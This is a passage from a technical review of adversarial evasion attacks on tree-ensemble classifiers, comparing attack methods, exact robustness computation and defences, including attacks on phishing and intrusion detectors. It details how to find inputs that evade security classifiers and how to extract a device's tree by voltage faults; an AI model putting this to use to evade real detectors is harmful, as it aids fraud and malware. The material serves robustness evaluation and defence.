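When the attack stops, no one-leaf change leads to a closer adversarial example. Some one-leaf changes may still bring the input closer but restore the original label. Zhang and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that no valid combination of the leaves in the tuples these changes produce gives a closer adversarial example either, however many trees change at once.

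In the three-tree example, suppose the attack stops at a, which reaches leaves 4, 5 and 9. Replacing either leaf 5 with leaf 8 or leaf 9 with leaf 10 brings the input closer in ℓ∞ but restores the original label. The theorem rules out making both changes together.

The proof uses the fact that the ensemble sums its trees' outputs. If the score is 2 above the decision threshold and each change alone restores the label, then each change lowers the score by at least 2. Two changes together lower it by at least 4, so the combination can't be adversarial.

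The theorem does not cover leaves that become reachable only after another tree has changed. Two trees with a single feature x are enough to show this:

- Tree A gives −2 if x ≤ 6, and +1 if x > 6.
- Tree B gives −1 if x ≤ 2, +3 if 2 < x ≤ 3, and +1 if x > 3.

The score is positive for 2 < x ≤ 3 and for x > 6. With x₀ = 0, r* is 2. An attack that starts above 6 first moves down to 6. Changing only tree A's leaf leads to the range from 3 to 6, where the score is −1. Tree B's other two leaves require x to be at most 3, which is impossible while tree A stays in its leaf for x > 6. The attack therefore stops at three times r*, because it would have to change both leaves at once to reach the range from 2 to 3.

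Real ensembles have the same problem. On HIGGS, the attack's final tuple differed from the exact solution in a median of 23 of the 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a search that could change eight leaves at a time would probably reach the exact solution on half of the inputs, but it would have to check far more tuples at each step.

### Distances on the boosted models

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on the nine boosted ensembles from the previous section. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances for three of them and for the robustly trained MNIST model. Asterisks mark averages over smaller samples.

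| Attack | Access | breast-cancer | HIGGS | MNIST | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.513 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | 0.256 | 0.012 | 0.117 | 0.389 |
| Cube | Scores | 0.530 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.296 |
| Training-region search | Trees and training data | 0.247 | 0.099* | 0.983 | 0.690 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | Trees | 0.235 | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.290 |
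| MILP (exact) | Trees | 0.222 | 0.004* | 0.014* | 0.270* |

On the ordinary MNIST model, the average distance was about 14 times the exact value for Sign-OPT, about 8 times for HopSkipJumpAttack, 4 times for Cube and twice for the leaf-tuple attack. On the breast-cancer model, which has only four trees and ten features, the two label-only attacks, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack, came within about 16% of the exact value.

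The gaps are also much smaller on the robustly trained MNIST model, where Sign-OPT's distance was 1.9 times the exact value, r*, and the leaf-tuple attack's was 1.07 times. Robust training raised r* about 19-fold, but Sign-OPT's distance rose only 2.6-fold and HopSkipJumpAttack's 3.3-fold. Both attacks therefore greatly understate the improvement, as OPT-attack did. The leaf-tuple attack's distance rose tenfold, about half the increase in r*.

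Sign-OPT did poorly even in ℓ2, the norm it was originally designed for, so the choice of norm doesn't explain its results. Its average ℓ2 distance on the ordinary MNIST model was 1.20, 28 times the exact value of 0.043, while the leaf-tuple attack averaged 0.072. A likely reason is that Sign-OPT makes small changes to many pixels that have no effect on the label. These changes add up in ℓ2, whereas ℓ∞ counts only the largest one.

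The leaf-tuple attack took 0.24 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 3.7 seconds for Sign-OPT, 4.4 for Cube and about six minutes for MILP. On HIGGS it took 0.036 seconds, while MILP took 52 minutes. For HopSkipJumpAttack on MNIST, the paper gives 1.8 seconds in its text but 28.7 in its table, with a note that the running time fluctuated, so neither figure is a safe basis for comparison.

On random forests, the leaf-tuple attack came within 17% of the exact ℓ∞ distance on all nine datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not run the label-only attacks on forests, so these results don't show how much the attack gains from knowing a forest's trees.

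### Cube and the value of a score

Cube comes from Andriushchenko and Hein's 2019 paper on robust boosting. It picks a few features at random, changes each by the full amount that the ℓ∞ limit allows, and keeps the change if it lowers the functional margin. This margin is the ensemble's score, multiplied by +1 or −1 to make it positive when the model is right. Zhang and colleagues class Cube as a black-box attack, but it needs scores as well as labels.

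Suppose Cube attacks the toy ensemble at x₀ = (2, 2) with a limit of 4.5. The score is −4, so the margin is 4. Raising x₁ to 6.5 changes the score to −1 and lowers the margin to 1, so Cube keeps the change. Raising x₂ to 6.5 as well changes the score to +2 and flips the label. A label-only attacker would still have seen "minus" after the first change and could not have known that the change helped.

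Cube's steps are large enough to cross thresholds, so it gets information from scores that are useless for estimating a gradient.

Cube's poor result on breast-cancer shows that access to scores doesn't guarantee a good search. Zhang and colleagues call the method unreliable on that dataset without explaining why. One possibility is that, with only four trees, most random changes leave the score unchanged and so provide no information to guide the search.

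### Searching only where there is training data

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* introduced an attack for any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions, each with a single label. The exact version finds the point nearest the input in every region whose label differs from the input's, then returns the closest of these points. This is fast for a single tree, but a large ensemble has far too many regions to check.

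The approximate version checks only a fixed number of regions. It takes the training examples closest to x₀ that have a different label, finds the region around each one, and returns the nearest point in any of those regions. The attacker therefore needs the training data as well as the trees.

This worked well on the four-tree breast-cancer model, where only the leaf-tuple attack did better. On MNIST its average distance was 0.983, close to the maximum of 1. With hundreds of trees, the region around a training digit is probably so small that its nearest point is almost as far from x₀ as the digit itself. That distance is usually close to 1 because two different digits usually have at least one pixel that is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other.

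More recent methods use the same shortcut. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) tested one of them, LIRE, on random forests with 100 trees. On five tabular datasets, its average distances were 1.1 to 3.4 times the exact values.

### Access or a better search?

The training-region search had the most access of any attack in the comparison but produced the largest distances on MNIST, so access alone does not guarantee small distances.

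Zhang and colleagues also compared three searches that all had full access to the trees. On MNIST, the exact ℓ2 distance was 0.043, and the searches gave these averages:

| Change allowed in one step | Average ℓ2 distance | Time per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the nearest threshold on one feature | 0.229 | 0.07 s |
| Change one leaf and keep all the others | 0.108 | 0.11 s |
| Move to the nearest point of any leaf in any tree | 0.081 | 2.37 s |

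The middle row is the leaf-tuple attack without its random changes, which brought it down to 0.072. The last search lets other trees' leaves change as a side effect, so it must query the whole ensemble for each candidate.

A label-only attacker could roughly imitate the first of these searches by moving one feature at a time towards its original value and using binary search to find where the original label returns. At ten queries per pixel, one pass over an MNIST digit takes about 8,000 queries. Zhang and colleagues did not test this imitation, and it might do worse than the search it copies. But 0.229 is less than a fifth of Sign-OPT's 1.20, which suggests that much of Sign-OPT's gap comes from a search method that doesn't suit trees.

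Results for different label-only attacks support the same conclusion. In 2019, Chen and colleagues measured an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.070 for OPT-attack on the same MNIST model. Sign-OPT's 0.195 is almost three times as large, even though Sign-OPT is newer and both attacks use only labels. The number of starting examples also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack one each, while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack had 20.

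Access to the trees gives the attacker information that is hard to get from labels. An attacker who knows the thresholds can't accidentally step over a thin region, and can find a useful leaf beyond a region with the original label without probing for it. At a corner where several features must cross their thresholds together, random label queries rarely succeed, but the leaf's box gives every threshold directly.

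An attacker may also be able to obtain this access. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes an attack on a decision tree running on a small device. The attack disturbs the device's voltage to cause errors at chosen nodes, then recovers the features and thresholds from the results. In a test on a Raspberry Pi board with a diabetes model of depth 5 and 11 leaves, failed attempts to cause an error added about 1,900 queries. The demonstration covers a single small tree, and the attacker needs physical access to the device.

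### Ten thousand attacks on one ensemble

Testing or hardening a model can require adversarial examples for thousands of inputs. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) that most of these examples change the same few features. In 10,000 exact solutions for each of the MNIST and webspam datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the solutions.

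The method first attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It then allows changes only to the features that changed most often, starting with 5% of all features and going up to 40% if the search misses too many adversarial examples. For each new input, the method fixes all other features and removes the branches that the input can no longer reach. An adversarial example for the smaller ensemble is also valid for the original one, because it follows the same paths in both. If the smaller ensemble has no adversarial example, the original may still have one, so the "mixed" version repeats the search with all features.

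Cascioli and colleagues tried this with MILP and with a faster heuristic attack called Veritas. Veritas looks for the input within a fixed radius, here 0.3, that gets the highest score for the wrong label. The table shows the results for 10,000 MNIST digits on an XGBoost model that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

| Features searched | MILP time | MILP average ℓ∞ distance | Veritas time | Veritas average ℓ∞ distance |
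|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.9 min | 0.006 | 48 s | 0.289 |
| Common ones only | 3.4 min | 0.021 | 19 s | 0.253 |
| Common ones, then all if needed | 4.7 min | 0.020 | 22 s | 0.257 |

Across all ten datasets and three model types, the restricted search was on average nine times faster than the full one and succeeded on about 90% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. The mixed version was four times faster and kept the full search's success rate.

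The MILP finds r* when it searches all features. Searching only the common ones is faster, but it more than tripled the average distance on MNIST. The mixed version has nearly the same problem, because it stops as soon as the restricted search finds any adversarial example. It still correctly counts the inputs that are vulnerable within a given radius, but its distances are only upper bounds on r*.

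Veritas's distances are even less informative about robustness. It uses nearly all of the allowed radius to maximise the model's confidence in the wrong label, so its average distance was about 48 times r*. Cascioli and colleagues found it 25 to 60 times faster than the leaf-tuple attack at the same success rate, but Veritas only had to find an adversarial example within the radius, while the leaf-tuple attack searched for the smallest distance.

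### Exact search in 2026

Recent work on counterfactual explanations has made r* much faster to compute. The search is the same, except that an explanation may also have to exclude unrealistic changes.

*Counterfactual Maps* does most of its computation once per model. It converts a random forest into an equivalent set of non-overlapping labelled boxes. It then groups nearby boxes with the same label, groups those groups, and so on. Each group has an outer box that contains all its members. The distance from x₀ to the outer box is a lower bound on the distance to every member, so the search can skip the whole group once it has found a box closer than that bound.

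On a diabetes dataset with eight features and a forest of 100 trees, the preparation took about 8 minutes and the next 1,000 exact solutions took 32 seconds. OCEAN, a recent MILP method, took almost 12 hours on the same inputs. Khouna and colleagues tested datasets with up to 23 features and described the conversion into boxes as the main obstacle to larger models.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conversion. Two values of a feature reach the same leaves if no threshold lies between them, so the solver only has to choose an interval between thresholds for each feature. As it fixes intervals and leaves, it rules out others that are inconsistent with them.

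On random forests of 100 trees with averaged outputs, this method's median time per input in ℓ1 ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten tabular datasets, compared with 5.8 to 62 seconds for OCEAN. This method was also faster in ℓ2. Each method proved its solution optimal within 15 minutes for more than 99% of the inputs, on both forests and boosted trees. When the trees voted instead of averaging their outputs, a solver based on true-or-false variables was usually fastest.

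*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that divides the input space into cells and counts those where a small change to a chosen set of features can flip the label, rather than finding the nearest adversarial example. A model with one fragile spot and a model that is fragile almost everywhere could have the same r* at a given input, but their counts would be very different.

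The owner of a tabular model with about 100 shallow trees can now often compute r* in seconds and has little need for an approximate attack. The two papers on exact search tested no inputs with hundreds of features. On models with that many features, such as the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST ensembles, MILP took 6 to 15 minutes per input in Zhang and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests, while the leaf-tuple attack took less than half a second.

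## Tree classifiers for security and tabular data

Security teams use random forests and boosted trees to detect phishing, malware and online fraud. To evade such a model, an attacker needs a record that the model mislabels and that a real web page or network connection could produce. Most tests of attacks on tree models omit this second requirement, including a recent comparison on security data.

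### Five attacks on phishing and intrusion detectors

In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev published tests on four datasets. One describes web addresses, half of them used for phishing. The others, UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, describe network traffic, some of it from attacks. The researchers rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then trained a random forest and an XGBoost model of 100 or 200 trees on each dataset.

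Two of the five attacks, FGSM and PGD, need gradients, so they ran only on a small neural network. The other three, ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, ran on the trees. HopSkipJumpAttack is the only hard-label attack of the five, since ZOO and Square Attack use the model's scores.

The results use a robustness index that the same researchers introduced in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026):

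RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the model's accuracy when the attack can change each feature by up to ε. With ε_max at 0.3, the index is the average accuracy over all values of ε from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Very different models can have the same index. A model that is 98% accurate up to ε = 0.11 and always wrong beyond it scores about 0.36, and so does one whose accuracy drops to 36% as soon as ε exceeds 0 and stays there.

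If an attack always found the nearest adversarial example, the index would be the average of r*/0.3, with r* set to 0 for inputs the model already misclassifies and capped at 0.3. Real attacks miss some adversarial examples, so each measured index is an upper bound on that average.

| Dataset (features) | Model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
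| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
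| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO made XGBoost look almost fully robust, with an index of 0.980. Square Attack lowered the index to 0.362, so the average r*, capped at 0.3, is at most about 0.11 standard deviations. On each dataset, the gap between the two attacks averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 over five random seeds.

The choice of attack also reverses the ranking of the two phishing models. XGBoost looks more robust than the forest under ZOO and much less robust under Square Attack. Even the Square Attack ranking isn't certain, because the forest's 0.793 is only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it below XGBoost's 0.362.

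### Small steps, large steps and scores

ZOO estimates the gradient with the finite-difference method from the first section, then moves each feature in the direction given by the sign of the estimate. On XGBoost the estimate is usually zero, because a small change rarely moves the record to a different leaf in any tree, so it gives the attack no direction to follow.

Square Attack makes large random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. Large changes cross thresholds, as with the Cube attack in the previous section, so the score shows whether a change helped. Square Attack had only 150 queries per record, whereas ZOO had 980 for each limit on the phishing data.

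Rajhans and Khawarev gave ZOO more queries by raising the number of steps from 20 to 200, but XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920 in that test. They conclude that the failure is inherent in the model's flat score. However, they varied the number of steps and the share of features sampled, not the size of the finite-difference step. A larger finite-difference step would sometimes cross a threshold and return a non-zero difference.

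ZOO worked better on the random forests. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging, which they say makes the boundary smoother, but a forest's score is still constant inside each leaf box. Depth may also explain the difference. The phishing forest's 200 trees could be 12 levels deep and XGBoost's only 6, which allows up to about 819,000 threshold tests in the forest and 12,600 in XGBoost. With more thresholds, a small step is more likely to cross one. The study did not vary depth separately, so it can't show which explanation is right.

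Against the neural network, PGD did less damage than FGSM, even though it repeats the gradient step that FGSM takes once. On the phishing data, PGD left the index at 0.725, compared with 0.610 for FGSM. PGD's step size is enough to explain this, although a single step that beats many small ones can also be a sign of gradient masking, as the RayS section explained. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.1, even when the limit was 0.3. On UNSW-NB15, raising the step size to 0.05 lowered PGD's index from 0.761 to 0.679, below FGSM's 0.713.

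### The hard-label attack with a small budget

HopSkipJumpAttack found more adversarial examples than ZOO on all four XGBoost models because it doesn't depend on small changes in the score. Square Attack did better still on all eight tree models. On the UNSW-NB15 forest, Square Attack scored 0.184, compared with 0.844 for HopSkipJumpAttack, which did slightly worse than ZOO there.

The hard-label attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, had very few queries: it ran for eight rounds and estimated each direction from 20 random vectors, whereas the original attack starts with 100. On a flat face of the boundary, the expected cosine between a 20-vector estimate and the true normal is about 0.75 with 10 features and 0.36 with 83. This partly fits the XGBoost results, where HopSkipJumpAttack came close to Square Attack on the 10-feature dataset and fell well behind on the three larger ones.

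The number of features only partly explains these results. The largest XGBoost gap was on UNSW-NB15, which has 43 features, rather than on HIKARI-2021, which has 83. Against the forests, HopSkipJumpAttack did better with 83 features than with 43. Its indices also come from only 120 records per model, compared with 300 for the other two attacks. The study shows that testing with a small label-only query budget can badly overstate robustness, but it doesn't show how well the attack would do with several thousand queries.

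Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained the models after adding Square Attack examples equal in number to 25% of the training set. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of accuracy. This could mean that adversarial examples moved further away, or only that Square Attack became less effective at finding them. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJumpAttack. The similar gains under two different attacks are encouraging, but a certified lower bound would be much stronger evidence.

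### Adversarial records that cannot exist

None of the five attacks checked whether the records it produced were possible. In UNSW-NB15, for instance, the researchers converted the names of protocols, services and connection states to whole numbers, so an attack can produce a value that falls between the numbers for two protocols and matches neither.

The phishing data has a similar problem. Rajhans and Khawarev describe its features as two- or three-valued, although they later mention some with a wide range. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a change of 0.3 standard deviations moves it by at most 0.15, which is too little to reach the other valid value. Every change the test allowed to such a feature therefore produced an impossible record.

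Suppose a detector takes three inputs: the number of packets in a connection, the total bytes in thousands, and a protocol code that can be 0, 1 or 2. It returns "benign" if the total is above 6.2 or the protocol code is above 0.5, and "malicious" otherwise. The original connection has 4 packets, 5,800 bytes and protocol code 0, so the detector labels it "malicious". Each packet can carry at most 1,500 bytes.

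| Changed record | ℓ2 distance | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 packets, 6,201 bytes | 0.40 | No, 4 packets can carry only 6,000 bytes |
| Protocol code 0.51 | 0.51 | No, this protocol doesn't exist |
| Protocol code 1 | 1.00 | Only if the attacker can switch protocols |
| 5 packets, 6,201 bytes | 1.08 | Yes |

The nearest adversarial point is at distance 0.40, so r* = 0.40. If the attacker must keep the original protocol, the nearest valid adversarial record is 2.7 times as far away.

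The order also depends on the units. If the detector counted bytes instead of thousands of bytes, both changes to the byte count would have a distance of about 401, and the non-existent protocol would become the nearest adversarial point. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as the 2026 study did, removes this dependence. But the distance then reflects how much a feature varies in the training data, which may have little to do with how hard it is to change.

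Valid records are only some of the points in the feature space, so the distance to the nearest valid adversarial record is at least r*. Any certified lower bound on r* therefore still holds when the attacker must produce a valid record. An upper bound carries over only if the adversarial example is itself valid. In the packet example, an attack that returned 6,201 bytes in 4 packets would show that r* is at most about 0.40, but it would give no upper bound on the distance to an adversarial connection that could actually occur.

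Rajhans and Khawarev's indices could understate the difficulty of a realistic attack, because excluding impossible records can only make the attacker's task harder. They are therefore wrong to call the indices conservative upper bounds on that difficulty.

### Keeping each candidate valid

Repairing a record after the attack finishes may undo the attack. In the packet example, reducing the total to 6,000 bytes makes the record possible but restores the label "malicious", while adding a fifth packet keeps the label "benign". A hard-label attack can avoid this by repairing each candidate before querying the model.

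*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) compares constrained and unconstrained versions of two hard-label attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack and Boundary Attack. The data has one column for each possible value of a category called "State", and in a valid record one of these columns is 1 and the rest are 0. Unconstrained HopSkipJumpAttack produced values as high as 247,739 in these columns. Attacks written for images often apply one permitted range to every feature, which could explain values this large. The constrained version kept the records valid and took little extra time. Constrained Boundary Attack stayed closer to the original records than constrained HopSkipJumpAttack did, the reverse of their usual order on ImageNet.

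Relationships between columns are harder to preserve than ranges and categories. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack and runs them on four tree-based models. The adapted attacks don't change features that an attacker can't edit. Other features depend on each other. If height or weight changes, for example, body mass index has to change too, according to a known formula. When there is no formula, the method trains a regression model to predict the dependent feature from the others. The prediction makes the altered record more plausible but doesn't guarantee that such a record could exist.

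Itzhakev and colleagues also argue that a change can be easy to notice even when the distance is small. People can judge whether two images look alike, but only an expert can do that for a row of medical or financial data, and a single inconsistent value may reveal the change. They therefore compare each adversarial record with ordinary records from the class that the model assigned to it. For example, a low income may be common among all loan applicants but rare among those the model approves.

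These checks are still not standard. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests attacks on network intrusion data, recommends that future evaluations enforce rules on which features can change, their types and ranges, and the relationships between them.

### A label-only attack for mixed columns

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed a hard-label attack for tables with both numerical and categorical columns. The first author withdrew the paper in November 2025, two months after its release, with the comment "Paper revision", so its results are provisional. The attack works as follows:

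1. Rank the features by their influence on the prediction, using a method called SHAP.
2. Make random changes, choosing influential features more often, and increase their size until the label changes. Replace a category only with another valid category.
3. Run a binary search between the last record with the original label and the first with a different one.
4. Move one feature at a time back towards its original value, undoing any move that restores the original label.

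Kazoom and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, the boosted-tree libraries XGBoost and CatBoost, and two transformer models, RoBERTa and TabPFN. On three small datasets, Titanic, Balance-Scale and TicTacToe, it succeeded on every record for every model. On forest cover types and credit card approvals, the success rate was between 95% and 98%, except on a RoBERTa model without fine-tuning, where it was 100%. The rate for XGBoost was 96.4% on forest cover types and 95.8% on credit card approvals.

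The paper describes the attack as needing few queries but reports only the number of iterations, each of which can take several queries. The average ranged from about 3 to 8 iterations on the three small datasets and was usually at the maximum of 10 on the other two. Without query totals, the attack's efficiency can't be compared with that of HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT.

The success rates are also hard to interpret because the results table gives no distances. Without a limit on the size of the change, an attacker could replace the whole record with one from another class and always succeed.

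On two of the datasets, even a small successful change may not reveal a flaw in the model. Balance-Scale gives the weight and distance on each side of a scale, and the model predicts which way it tips. If an attack increases one weight, the correct answer may change, and a perfect model would change its label too. The same applies to TicTacToe, where the model predicts whether x has won. Changing one square can also create an impossible position, such as a full board with six x's and three o's instead of five and four.

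### Does SHAP need more than labels?

SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one record and its average output, and divides it among the features. To measure a feature's share, it compares the output with and without that feature's value, filling in missing values from other records. It then averages the difference over combinations of the other features.

Labels are enough to do this in principle. In the toy ensemble from the first section, let (8, 7) be the record to explain and (2, 2) the source of missing values. If "plus" counts as 1 and "minus" as 0, queries at (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 7) return 0, and a query at (8, 7) returns 1. The label changes only when both features change, so each feature gets a share of one half. With scores, the four outputs would be −4, −1, −1 and +2, and each share would be 3.

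In practice, SHAP needs background records and many model evaluations. Rajhans and Khawarev used 200 feature combinations and 100 background records for their neural network, which can mean 20,000 evaluations per explanation. A label-only attacker would need a query for each one. Kazoom and colleagues do not report how many queries they used for SHAP.

The paper's example also appears to use more than labels. The SHAP plot for one Balance-Scale record shows a model output of 0.667. A forest that returned only labels would output 0 or 1 for a single record, so 0.667 must be a class probability. The binary search and the final moves need only labels, but the ranking in that example used scores. A fair label-only test would compute SHAP from labels, count the queries this takes, and compare the result with a random ranking.

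The attack also uses SHAP to measure distance, weighting the change in each feature by that feature's SHAP value. A feature with no measured influence can therefore change without adding to the distance. Because the weights depend on the model, a smaller distance on one model doesn't necessarily mean that model is less robust than another.

### Different costs for raising and lowering a feature

Some changes are much easier to make than others, even when both produce valid records. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang et al., 2019) gives the example of a malware author who can easily remove a digital signature but can hardly add one from Microsoft. A norm can't represent this difference because it assigns the same length to a change and its reverse.

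Their method trains trees with separate limits on how far an attacker can raise or lower each feature. Experts rate the attacker's cost for each direction of change as negligible, low, medium or high, and lower costs allow larger changes. In a test on Twitter spam, 25 features described each post, its author and the chain of links it contained. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, one model used limits of 0.12 for negligible costs, 0.06 for low, 0.03 for medium and 0 for high.

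Under these limits, the geographical distance that a chain of links covers can rise by 0.12 but can't fall, because spammers often use rented or hijacked servers in many countries and have little control over where those servers are. The number of tweets from an account can fall by 0.12 but rise by only 0.03, since an unusually active account attracts attention.

The algorithm picks the threshold with the best worst-case split, as in the robust training described earlier. It approximates the worst case by going one at a time through the examples that could cross the threshold within these limits and putting each on the side that makes the split worse.

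To measure the result, Chen and colleagues replaced distance with a total cost:

Σⱼ (wⱼ⁺ · increase in feature j + wⱼ⁻ · decrease in feature j)

The four classes have weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity, so the attacker can't make a change that has infinite weight. The researchers computed the exact minimum with MILP, though a hard-label attack could also search for a low-weight change.

| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average minimal cost |
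|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for all features, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for all features, 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-based limits 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-based limits 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

The paper's main result, a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, comes from the fourth row. Some of that increase may be due to model size, because the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8 and the robust ones had 150 trees of depth up to 24.

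An equal limit of 0.10 gave the highest evasion cost but also 12% false positives, which would be a serious problem for a spam filter. Cost-based limits offer a better compromise. The model in the last row was more accurate than the one with an equal limit of 0.03, had half as many false positives and had a higher evasion cost. Widening the limits did not always help. With limits of 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and 0, the minimal cost was only 0.034.

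### Query limits, fees and monitoring

A model's owner can query it as often as needed, but an outside attacker usually faces limits. Itzhakev and colleagues treat the number of queries as part of the attacker's risk. Brendel and colleagues showed on Clarifai that a label-only attack can work against a live service, but a successful attack may still be too slow or expensive to be worthwhile.

Fees matter most for attacks that need many queries. If a service charged $1 per 1,000 queries, the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack used on an ImageNet photograph would cost $1,200, and the 3,000 that HopSkipJumpAttack needed to reach a median distance of 3 on the black-and-white digits would cost $3. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the first attack would take more than three years and the second would take three days.

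Querying a security system can take money or effort even when the system charges no fee. Testing a web address may mean registering a domain, and testing a network detector may mean sending real traffic. Some detectors never return a label to the sender, who has to infer it from whether a message arrives or a connection stays open. This inference can be wrong, which causes the same problem for binary search as a classifier that answers at random.

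A service can also watch for runs of similar queries, since hard-label attacks repeatedly test small variations of one input. But normal traffic can contain such runs too. A loan applicant may try several amounts, and automated systems generate many nearly identical network connections. A strict rule would flag some of this traffic, but loosening it would let some attacks through. The owner therefore has to measure false alarms on normal traffic as well as detection rates on known attacks.

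A separate safeguard is to check each record for impossible or unusual combinations of values. This check could reject 6,201 bytes in 4 packets however few queries came before it, but it would not reject the 5-packet version, which is a possible connection.

None of these measures changes r*. A query limit may stop an attacker from finding a nearby adversarial example, but the example still exists, and an ordinary input may match it by chance. To find out how robust the model is, its owner should test it without the limits, then measure separately how much protection the service adds.
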